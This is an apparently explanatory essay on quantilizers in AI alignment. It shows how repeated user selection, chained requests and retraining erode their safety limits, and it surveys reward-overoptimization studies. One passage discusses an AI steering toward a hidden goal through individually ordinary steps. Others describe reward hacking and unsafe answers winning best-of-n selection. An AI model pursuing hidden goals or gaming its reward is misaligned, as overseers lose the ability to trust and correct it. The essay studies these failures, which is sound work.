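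Slowness makes an outer loop safer only if the loop meets much the same condition. A user who builds a business through a hundred successive requests may wait a day between them, but the wait helps only if she uses it to check the latest result and any fault shows up before the next request builds on it. A pricing scheme that is illegal only in combination with a certain marketing campaign would pass a check made before the campaign existed.

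Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, shows how easily a repeated request can undo a safeguard. Usually the oracle writes an answer, receives no reward, and shuts down before anyone reads it. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. But people whose answer has been hidden still want one, and the obvious step is to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle might anticipate it and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, although the design was meant to produce a forecast free of any such influence.

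Slowness also limits only the rate of selection. Fifty choices among four drafts can add a hundred bits, however long they take. The reply therefore holds only if people stop after a while or check as they go, and don't let a faster system choose for them.

### Short steps towards what the user likes

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a design that makes the outer loop part of the system. In short-term quantilization, the AI plans only a short stretch ahead. It looks for a strategy that the user could have carried out alone, though only with some luck. The strategy must also lead to a situation that the user will judge to be good when the stretch ends. The AI then does the same for the next stretch. The base distribution is the user's own behaviour, so anything the user would almost never do stays unlikely.

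Kosoy's example is chess. Every few moves, the AI reaches a position that the user recognises as good but could have reached only by luck. Over a whole game, the AI therefore plays well above the user's own level. Kosoy concedes that it would play worse than an AI that simply tried to win, and that such a system might not be able to compete with an unconstrained, unaligned one, though it might still be good enough.

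A commenter raised two objections. One was that computers are so much better than people at chess that people misjudge many of the moves both would rate highly. Those moves may turn out well, but not for the reasons people think. The other was that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps to its usual tenfold limit only if it chooses a whole game at once. If it chooses afresh at each stretch, the limit is multiplied by ten each time, reaching a hundred after two stretches and ten billion after ten. An AI with a strong preference for some distant outcome could use this freedom to steer towards it through individually ordinary steps.

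Kosoy answered that the commenter had misunderstood the design. In each stretch, the AI is only trying to do well on the user's evaluation at the end of it. It doesn't set itself a distant goal and then look for an inconspicuous route there. The commenter accepted that the hidden-goal story didn't fit such a system, but added that the design then depends heavily on the user's evaluations.

Both of them seem to be right. Even with Kosoy's correction, the limit for the whole sequence still grows tenfold with each stretch. But the correction changes what the selection is for, so nothing in the system pushes all the steps in one harmful direction unless the user's own judgement does. A chess player, for example, might overvalue captured pieces and pay too little attention to the king's safety. The AI could then offer a series of positions, each with more captures and a more exposed king, and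 the player would welcome each one until checkmate was unavoidable. A player whose errors were random would be in less danger. The reply therefore depends on users whose mistakes don't consistently point the same way, or who notice the drift in time to reverse it.

### Letting the proxy's reliability set q

Kosoy's reply also depends on choosing a suitable limit for each step. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a general weakness of quantilizers, because it is hard to know which fraction to allow and which base distribution to use. Jeremy Gillen has proposed a rule for choosing the fraction, in which designers first measure how reliable the proxy is in ordinary situations and then allow only as much optimization as that reliability supports.

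Taylor had already worked out a simple version of this. It assumes that the proxy and the true value both run from 0 to 1 and differ by at most k on average across the base distribution. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q, a guarantee of the same form as Carey's. A smaller q raises both the average proxy score and the possible error, k/q. If the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. With k = 0.01, the guaranteed true value is 0.49 for plain imitation (q = 1) and 0.73 for q = 0.5, and it peaks at about 0.86 near q = 0.14. At q = 0.01 the guarantee is worthless, because the possible error is as large as the whole scale. A more reliable proxy would justify a smaller q.

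Gillen's own version starts from a learned probability distribution over what people's values might be. Designers measure its reliability by how much probability it gives, on average, to the true value of ordinary behaviour, and they can estimate this from examples kept out of training. Gillen then looks for the way of choosing actions with the best guaranteed result, given that reliability. The answer is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring actions, because their estimated values are too uncertain.

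This rule can account for users' choices, though Gillen doesn't use it for that. In the example above, the proxy can support making an action about seven times as likely, which is 2.8 bits of selection. If a user takes the best of ten draws from the quantilizer with q = 0.14, the possible average error rises from about 0.07 to 0.7, and the guaranteed value falls below 0.3 even if the chosen output has a perfect score. A designer who expected this could leave the selection to the user by having the system only imitate ordinary behaviour and offer seven draws. The user could then choose among them by any standard without making any output more than seven times as likely, so the possible average error would stay at about 0.07.

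The calculation works only if someone fixes the number of draws in advance and users keep to it. A commenter on Gillen's proposal doubted that people would, arguing that it will always be tempting to let a system optimize slightly more, since each small increase does little harm, and that people may not realise they have crossed a dangerous threshold until afterwards. Gillen agreed that this was a problem, but hoped that people would be less tempted to tamper with a limit derived from evidence than with one picked by hand. Gillen also doesn't expect to need the limit for ever, because the plan is to use the first highly capable AI, softly optimized, to help find a more permanent solution to alignment.

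## How much selection repeated human choices add

Suppose that one in a million business plans by ordinary consultants would ruin a firm's customers, and that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects from such plans. The chance that a single run produces a ruinous plan is at most one in 100,000. An outer loop in which a user reads twenty plans and keeps one raises this limit twentyfold. If the user instead makes six requests that build on one another, there may be no limit.

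A one-in-a-million chance can grow at most a millionfold, or about 20 bits, before it becomes a certainty. The quantilizer already accounts for 3.3 of those bits, so if a loop can supply the remaining 16.6, the guarantee no longer puts any limit on that chance.

### Keeping one run out of twenty

A user who draws several plans can end up with a particular plan x only if at least one of the runs produces it. The chance of that is no more than the chances for the separate runs added together. With k runs,

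P(x) ≤ k × Q(x) ≤ (k/q) × D(x).

For k = 20 and q = 0.1, the multiplier is 200, so the chance that she keeps a ruinous plan is at most 2 in 10,000.

The limit holds whatever criterion she uses, even if she leaves the decision to someone who wants to ruin her customers. It also holds if the runs aren't independent.

Her criterion determines how far the true risk falls below the limit. Suppose a single run carries the full risk of one in 100,000 and the runs are independent. If she prefers a ruinous plan whenever she sees one, her risk is 1.9998 in 10,000, almost exactly the limit. If she picks without reading, it is one in 100,000, the same as for a single run. If she recognises ruinous plans and throws them out, she ends up with one only if all twenty are ruinous, a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

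Further layers of choice count in the same way. If ten users each keep one plan out of twenty and a manager then picks one of the ten, the manager's plan comes from 200 runs, and the limit is 2 in 1,000. The limit is the same whether a choice happens inside the machine or outside it. If the machine returns the best of ten imitations of a consultant, a user who keeps one of twenty such answers has in effect selected from 200 imitations.

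Researchers often describe best-of-n selection by its KL divergence, which has a simple formula. Give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1 according to the chooser's taste, and assume there are no ties. A single run is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. For the best of n runs to land at u, one run must land there and the other n − 1 must all land below it, so the density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

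KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 20, the divergence is 2.05 nats. This is less than the logarithm of the largest density ratio, log 20 or 3.00 nats, because only the very best-ranked outputs become a full twenty times likelier. Going from 20 runs to 200 adds only about 2.3 nats to the divergence but raises the limit on the chance of ruin tenfold.

### Running again until satisfied

For a user who keeps drawing until she likes a plan, what matters is a, the fraction of the machine's outputs that she would accept. Each run has a chance Q(x) × s(x) of giving her plan x and having her accept it, where s(x) is the chance that she accepts x when she sees it. After a rejection she starts again from the same position. The plan she finally keeps therefore has probability

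P(x) = Q(x) × s(x)/a ≤ D(x)/(q × a).

If she accepts one plan in twenty, she needs twenty runs on average, and the multiplier is again at most 200.

Suppose she ranks the machine's plans by its own score, predicted profit, and accepts only the top twentieth. The result is exactly a quantilizer with fraction q × a = 0.005.

This selection is somewhat stronger than choosing the best of twenty, although the limit is the same. Her final plan is always in the top twentieth, whereas a batch of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no plan that good. The KL divergence from the quantilizer is 3.00 nats, compared with 2.05 for the best of twenty.

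Nobody sets the acceptance rate a, and a demanding user can make it very small. The limit on the chance of ruin is 1% at one acceptance in a thousand and 100% at one in 100,000. Someone who spent five minutes on each plan and worked eight hours every day would need nearly three years to get through 100,000 plans. If she gave up after k runs, the multiplier could not exceed k/q, however high her standards. Human patience therefore limits the added selection, as long as she reads the plans herself. A script that discards every plan below some predicted profit could go through 100,000 without her noticing the number.

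The limits so far concern one user's risk. If a million users each draw one plan, the expected number of ruinous plans is at most ten, whereas a million consultants would produce one on average. If each user draws twenty plans and keeps the best, the limit rises to 200. A regulator would probably care about this total, though it hardly matters to any single user.

### Building each step on the last

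The sums are less forgiving when each request builds on the previous answer. At each step the base distribution is what a consultant would do next, given everything decided so far. The quantilizer can make each choice up to 1/q times likelier. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so after T steps

Q(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ × D(x₁, …, x_T).

For ten steps the multiplier is 10¹⁰, the figure behind the commenter's objection to Kosoy's short-term quantilization.

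A simple example reaches this limit. Take six business decisions: a low introductory price, a long contract, automatic renewal, a steep cancellation fee, the use of debt collectors, and a clause that forbids public complaints. Suppose one consultant in ten would make each decision, independently of the others, and only all six together ruin customers. One consultant in a million would then make all six. But if each decision has the highest predicted profit at its step, it makes up the entire top tenth of consultants' choices, so the quantilizer always chooses it. After six requests the user is certain to have the ruinous business, although no single step was unusual for a consultant. A quantilizer that ranked complete six-part plans would have produced it at most once in 100,000 times.

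The outcome is different if the harm happens within a single step. Suppose a consultant has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing outright theft at each step, whatever happened before. Over ten steps, the consultant's total risk is about one in 100,000 and the machine's is at most one in 10,000, which is still ten times as high.

So the danger comes from harms that only a combination produces, or from early steps that make later ones riskier.

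### Taylor's warning and quantilal control

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and these sums help explain why. A designer can quantilize each round separately or quantilize over strategies for the whole game, and both have a serious drawback.

Suppose a game has ten independent rounds, and the scores of ordinary actions in each round follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing from the top tenth of actions in every round gains about 17.5 points over ordinary play, but raises the safety limit to 10¹⁰. Choosing from the top tenth of whole-game strategies keeps the limit at 10 but gains only about 5.5 points, because lucky and unlucky rounds largely cancel out, so few ordinary strategies score much better than average over the whole game. Over a hundred rounds, whole-game quantilizing gains a tenth as much as round-by-round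 quantilizing. Dividing the tenfold limit evenly across ten rounds means choosing from the top 79% of actions in each, which gains only 3.6 points in total.

The formal definitions in Carey's tests treated a complete policy as a single "action" and scored it by its total over an entire episode. That works for pinball, which has a beginning and an end. It is much harder to apply to a user who decides on her next request after seeing the last answer, because nobody can rank whole interactions at the outset.

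The right assumption about hidden costs removes the dilemma. Taylor considered a series of independent games in which both the scores and the hidden costs add up. Quantilizing each round separately then keeps the total hidden cost within ten times that of the base distribution and still gains the full 17.5 points.

Kosoy's April 2018 post on "quantilal control", listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization* index, extended the idea to situations in which each action affects what happens next. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves between a limited number of states, and the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties along the way, with later ones usually counting for less.

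Under this assumption, an action has a hidden cost only through the states it leads to. What matters is how often the system visits each state compared with a reference policy, such as a person's normal behaviour. The quantilal policy maximizes

average reward − η × (largest visit ratio).

A state's visit ratio is its discounted frequency under a policy divided by its discounted frequency under the reference policy. The constant η is the highest average penalty people think the reference policy could incur. If a firm under human management spends 1% of its time in debt, a policy whose largest visit ratio is 10 may keep it in debt up to 10% of the time, however many small decisions lead there. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

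Whether this protects the customers in the six-decision example depends on what counts as a state. If "all six decisions taken" is a state, the reference policy reaches it once in a million times, and a visit ratio of 10 limits the machine to once in 100,000. If the states record only the current step and the latest decision, the machine visits each of the six decisions, including "long contract", ten times as often as a consultant does. Every visit ratio is still 10, but the ruinous combination is certain. The guarantee fails because it assumes that each penalty belongs to a single state, which is false here. A designer could include the whole history in each state, but the number of states would grow enormously, and the method would again be close to quantilizing over whole plans.

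User choices make long chains worse. If the user draws twenty candidates at each step and keeps one, each step can multiply the density ratio by 200. The upper bound on the chance of ruin is then 4% after two steps, and after three steps there is no meaningful bound.

### Retraining on what people keep

The consultants' plans remain the base distribution in the first three loops, but retraining changes the base distribution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the retraining loop mathematically. It starts from the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt so that the user can enlarge a favourite. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it.

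In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on a reward r. The chance of picking output x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K outputs, so an extra point of reward makes an output about 2.7 times as likely to win. The next model then learns the distribution of the picks exactly, and the process repeats. The new density is the old one multiplied by the average, over the possible competitors, of

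K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the competitors' total).

The numerator is K times one of the terms in the denominator, so the multiplier is always less than K.

Ten rounds of picking one output in four can therefore multiply an output's probability by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. At that point, the limit no longer rules out a one-in-a-million output becoming certain. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects the four candidates before the user sees them, each round can multiply the probability by up to 40, and the limit stops ruling this out after four rounds.

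The actual increase depends on which plans users prefer. Suppose there is no quantilizer, ordinary plans all have the same reward, and users comparing a ruinous plan directly with an ordinary one would choose the ruinous plan 88% of the time. The share of ruinous plans is then multiplied by about 2.8 per round at first, and rises from one in a million to about 3% after ten rounds. If users are indifferent, the share doesn't change. If they prefer the ordinary plan 88% of the time, ten rounds cut the share by a factor of about 40 million.

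Ferbach and colleagues also showed that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward. The average converges to the highest value of e^r among the outputs the first model could produce, and the variance falls to zero. If the first model gives the highest-reward outputs positive probability, the final model produces only those outputs, in their original proportions.

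This final model is itself a quantilizer. Its score is the users' taste, and its fraction is the share of top-rated outputs in the first model. For example, if one in 10,000 of the first model's plans had the top rating, and these included every ruinous plan, 1% of the final model's plans would be ruinous. If users rated ruinous plans slightly below the top, the ruinous share would eventually fall to zero. This assumes that users' taste stays the same from round to round, but seeing more of the selected outputs might change it.

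### A KL penalty that weakens with each round

When users choose among a very large number of candidates, one round of retraining multiplies each output's density by e^r(x) and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the density is proportional to D(x) × e^(t × r(x)). Training with a KL penalty of strength β leads to a density proportional to D(x) × e^(r(x)/β). The two are equal when

β = 1/t.

Ten rounds of users keeping what they like thus have the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds have the same result as β = 0.01. The developer needs no reward model and never has to decide to weaken the penalty, because each round of training on users' choices weakens it. With fewer candidates, the equality is no longer exact and selection is weaker, because an output's probability can grow by at most a factor of K, the number of candidates, in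 each round.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the process with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, they had the generator produce 50,000 new pictures, selected 2,500 of them, and trained it further on those. An image classifier provided the reward instead of human judges, so the experiment tested the mathematics of selection.

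When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost nothing but aeroplanes, as the theorem predicts. A second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden costs, because selection changed a feature of the pictures that wasn't part of the stated criterion. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, so it didn't favour any class by name. But the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes in the generator's output became steadily more lopsided.

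### Mixing in data that nobody selected

The drift slowed when the researchers put real photographs back into the training data. In a run with one-third selected output and two-thirds real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

The theorem behind this has a simple condition. If each pick is one out of K, and selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from the reference data stays bounded however many rounds follow. With s as the selected share, the bound is the logarithm of

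M = (1 − s)/(1 − s × K).

The reasoning behind it also limits the density ratio, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on that limit. Suppose no output is more than M times as likely in the model as in the reference data. Selection raises this ratio to at most K × M, and mixing in reference data lowers it to at most (1 − s) + s × K × M. The limit holds from round to round if this last value equals M. For choices of one in four with a fifth of the data selected, that gives M = 4. The one-in-a-million plan can then never become more common than 4 in a million in the model, or 4 in 100,000 in a single run of a quantilizer built on it.

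The condition is demanding. With one-in-four choices among plans that a quantilizer has already filtered, the factor per round is 40, so the selected share has to stay below a fortieth. Developers would also need to know which data nobody has selected. This is difficult for text and pictures from the web. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the large web dataset LAION-5B already contains generated images. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The CIFAR-10 run stayed stable when selected data made up a third of the total, even though the experiment kept one picture in twenty and the theorem covers a one-third share only when K is 2.

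### When the model also supplies the judge

In the retraining model, users' tastes stay the same while the system changes. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) considers a design in which the judging changes too. People provide the first base distribution and scoring rule, and a quantilizer uses them to choose question-answering systems. Those systems propose the base distribution and scoring rule for the next round. A company that has its current model grade the training data for the next one is doing something similar.

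Demski notes that the single-run limit seems to weaken with each further round until no limit remains. For a one-in-a-million chance and q = 0.1, that happens after six rounds. Errors can also build up by accident. If one round happens to choose a poor scoring rule, the next round uses it to choose poor systems, which then propose worse rules. Nothing in the procedure is guaranteed to correct this.

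The total risk might stay small if each round got better at recognising catastrophes. If each improved scoring rule removed 99% of the dangerous systems from the next base distribution, the chance of catastrophe would be at most one in 100,000 in the first round, one in a million in the second and one in ten million in the third. The total over any number of rounds would stay below 1.2 in 100,000. Demski would like such an argument but doesn't see how to show that the judging improves enough. A human outer loop needs the same argument, because retraining with a fixed fault in people's judgement only spreads the fault.

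### Where the limit wears down and where it disappears

The table compares the loops for q = 0.1 and a base chance of one in a million. For retraining, it assumes that users choose among quantilized plans and that the developer adds no reference data. It shows the retrained model's risk before any further quantilizing.

| Loop | Largest multiplier | Example | Limit on the chance of ruin | Limit reaches 100% at |
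|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1/q | q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | never |
| Best of k runs | k/q | k = 20 | 2 in 10,000 | 100,000 runs |
| Rerunning until satisfied | 1/(q × a) | a = 1/20 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 acceptance in 100,000 |
| T steps, each quantilized | (1/q)ᵀ | T = 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 steps |
| t rounds of retraining on one pick in K | (K/q)ᵗ | K = 4, t = 2 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 4 rounds |

Choosing among finished runs weakens the guarantee slowly, because each extra run adds the same small amount to the limit. A person who reads everything she chooses from will almost never use up 16.6 bits this way. Each chained request or round of retraining multiplies the limit, so ordinary use could remove the guarantee within a day of chained requests or a few model generations of retraining. The exceptions are chains whose hidden costs add up rather than multiply, and retraining with enough unselected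 data.

All these figures are worst cases, which assume that people choose the harmful output whenever it is an option. A limit of 100% means only that the theorem no longer rules anything out. Designers can't promise a lower limit without knowing how people will choose, but if they know that users tend to reject harmful plans, they can expect far less harm than the limits in the table.

The same multipliers apply to good outputs. If one consultant in a million would think of a brilliant plan, a user who keeps the best of twenty will find it at most 2 times in 10,000, even if she would recognise it immediately. To find it reliably, she needs a very large number of runs, a long chain of steps or several rounds of retraining, and any of these can remove the guarantee entirely.

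## What happens when outputs are selected over and over against an imperfect score

The limits on repeated selection are worst cases. In practice people choose by a score that is right fairly often, such as a rating, a test suite or a sales forecast. Only experiments can show how much people can select on such a score before the selection does harm, and researchers have run many since 2022. Most use best-of-n selection, with an automatic score in place of the user's taste.

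### The first overoptimization curves

Measuring how selection affects true quality requires ratings for thousands of outputs, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to compare pairs of answers from a language model, and trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers by the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

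The proxy score kept rising with n. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell, and a simple curve described it:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. The team chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and its predictions held up when tested for up to 60,000.

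The curve peaks at d = α/2β, so the position of the peak depends on the proxy. It returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If quality peaks at 100 draws, a user would still have about 74% of the peak gain at 10,000 draws, and the average answer would not fall to the level of an unselected one until about 5 million draws. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

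In a blog post on the same research, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for each point of quality gained or lost, so the two methods don't lose quality at the same divergence.

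They also tested the KL penalty, which made training settle earlier but didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that other training settings might change this result. If it holds generally, the penalty protects a model only while nobody moves it further by other means, such as retraining it on the outputs that users kept.

An outer loop in which developers collect fresh judgements and retrain the proxy could do better than a single long run or a loop that keeps using an old score. If they retrain the proxy k times along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round, and did not test it.

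### Later experiments with repeated draws

The 2022 experiments treated one model's scores as the truth. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead used questions with known answers. They had a small language model answer each question up to 512 times and kept the answer that a reward model rated highest. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per question. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

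Nine bits of selection, equivalent to choosing among 512 draws, can destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy if the score is bad enough. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 responses to a long calculation about laundry that got the wrong answer. A short, correct response to another question ranked 976th. A person might make the same mistake with one long answer but is unlikely to read 512 of them, whereas a script could select this hard without anyone noticing.

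Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treated answers with large prediction errors as unusual. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 draws. This supports the idea behind quantilizers that ordinary outputs are safer when the score is unreliable. But the second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so its measure of familiarity partly reflected whether an answer was in the expected format.

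Under best-of-n selection, true quality doesn't have to decline as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns: true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that no other pattern can occur for any bounded measure of true quality, but this is too general. If true quality rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, average true quality can change direction twice as n grows. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

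When there is a single peak, a developer can look for it with a sample of outputs whose true quality she knows. Khalaf and colleagues use such a sample to choose n, or to tune a softer selection that picks among the n candidates at random but favors higher scores. In a simulation where the proxy misranked only the top 5% of outputs, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n selection, starting at around 50 draws. The sample has to come from the loop that people will actually run, because a setting tuned for one choice among 50 may be wrong for a user who chooses again among the results.

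How far selection can usefully go also depends on how much the score's makers knew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, true quality can rise by at most

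σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among ordinary outputs, K is the KL divergence, and p is the chance that any given response in the training data is relevant to the current prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection has no more information to draw on. The logarithm grows slowly. If every comparison is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 37%. With p = 0.01 the ceiling starts lower and rises by about 84%, which is still little for 500 times as much data. The measured peaks fitted a curve of this shape well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of M fitted about equally well.

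Under this result, a user who reruns a system and sorts the outputs by the score it already used adds selection but no information, so the ceiling for that score still applies. If she reads the drafts and knows something about the subject, she also adds information, and the ceiling no longer applies to her.

### Light and heavy tails

The effect of more selection on quality depends mainly on whether the score's errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, or heavy-tailed. If they are heavy-tailed, a large enough pool of outputs will contain a few whose scores have very large errors.

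Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, with both quality and error normally distributed, each extra point of score brings a fixed fraction of a point of true quality on average. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is one half when the variances are equal. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but more selection always raises it, so this kind of error can't explain the falling curves. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that proxies fail on unusual outputs. For instance, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones are better, may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

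The table shows how much the tail of the error affects the average true quality of the outputs with the highest proxy scores. True quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light-tailed error is normal with variance 1. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1, and its chance of exceeding any larger number t is 1/t³. Its variance is 0.75, so it is the smaller error by that measure.

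| Share of outputs kept | Bits of selection | Quality with light-tailed error | Quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better, so a designer who tested only at that setting would prefer it. If a user then accepts only the top 1% of the quantilizer's outputs by the same score, the result is the one in the 1-in-1,000 row, where most of the benefit is gone.

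Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, generalize this comparison. They rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) on how closely the proxy and the goal agree among outputs with ever higher proxy scores. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimization stays useful, a case they call benign. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation among the top outputs first shrinks towards zero, which makes further selection useless. With a still heavier error tail, the correlation becomes negative and further selection lowers true quality, in the worst case without limit.

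In the table, quality falls only to the average of unselected outputs, because the error is independent of quality. Quality can fall below that average if the outputs with the largest errors are also the most harmful. For example, a trading strategy may have the highest predicted profits because it ignores the risk of a crash.

Maier and colleagues argue that harmful overoptimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy omits many things people care about and the error can grow in any of them. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they argue, developers need a principled limit on optimization. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues did not measure the errors of real proxies. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which appeared light-tailed on the whole. A limit is still reasonable,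 because a tail is hard to measure from ordinary samples. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or using a smaller model, but neither would prevent users from selecting further among the outputs.

### Rerunning code until the tests pass

Programmers often ask a model for a program, run the tests, and ask again if any test fails. This is an outer loop with no ranking in it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this loop in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), using two standard sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used more thorough tests to find which of the accepted programs were wrong.

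Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and 10% of the wrong ones pass the tests. Then 81% of the programs that pass will work, however many attempts it takes to get one. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 1,000 is correct and 2% of the wrong ones pass, fewer than 5% of the passing programs work. A programmer who made a single attempt at the harder problem would nearly always see it fail and know that she had no solution. If she keeps going until something passes, she will probably end up with a faulty program that looks correct.

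Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts could make a weak model as accurate as a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they counted a wrong program as worse than no program, the best number of attempts could be below ten, which a person with a coding assistant could easily exceed in an afternoon. Later attempts succeed mostly on problems the model finds hard, where passing the tests is the weakest evidence that a program is correct.

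Many systems filter outputs and then rank those that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested such a system with 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They drew up to 256 answers to each prompt, removed those that a safety model flagged, and kept the remaining answer with the highest reward score. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was safe. The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% for a single draw to 13.4% for 256 with one reward model, but fell to 6.8% when a different reward model scored the same answers.

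The filter had let through the same unsafe answers both times, so the difference came from the reward model. At 256 draws, only unsafe answers were left to choose from in 1.6% of cases. In the other failures, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second. More selection is therefore safer if the score tends to rank safe outputs higher. Wachi and colleagues also tried a softer selection rule with the second reward model, which chose unsafe answers more often (8.7%) than plain best-of-n selection did.

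They also built an example in which nearly all the selected outputs become unsafe. Their simulated filter passes one unsafe output for every 39 safe ones, and reward errors are spread five times as widely for unsafe outputs as for safe ones. The unsafe share of selected outputs rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. No one could predict this rise from the filter's error rate alone.

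### Picking the best leaderboard score or the significant result

Institutions run outer loops too, and often publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes determine each model's rating. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best rating. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

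A company that selects this way is partly selecting for luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, their ratings differed by 17 points. If 27 equally good versions get ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even though picking one version from 27 takes fewer than five bits of selection. If the versions really differ, the company also selects for whatever the voters like, which may not be what makes a model useful. The site's operators disputed parts of Singh and colleagues' analysis.

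In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues studied a similar problem among researchers. Social scientists now use language models to label texts, for example by political stance, and then test hypotheses on the labels. The labels vary with the researcher's choice of model and prompt. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

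Even without deliberate selection, labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half. A researcher who wanted a particular result could make almost anything look statistically significant by trying a few models and reworded prompts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 20 attempts would produce at least one 64% of the time. Real labelling errors can also be biased in one direction, which makes a false result easier to find.

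In both cases skilled professionals did the choosing, and a few bits of selection were enough to mislead. But the damage was a rating that was too high or a false finding, and a quantilizer's guarantee covers such mistakes only if somebody counts them as hidden costs.

### What carries over to quantilizers

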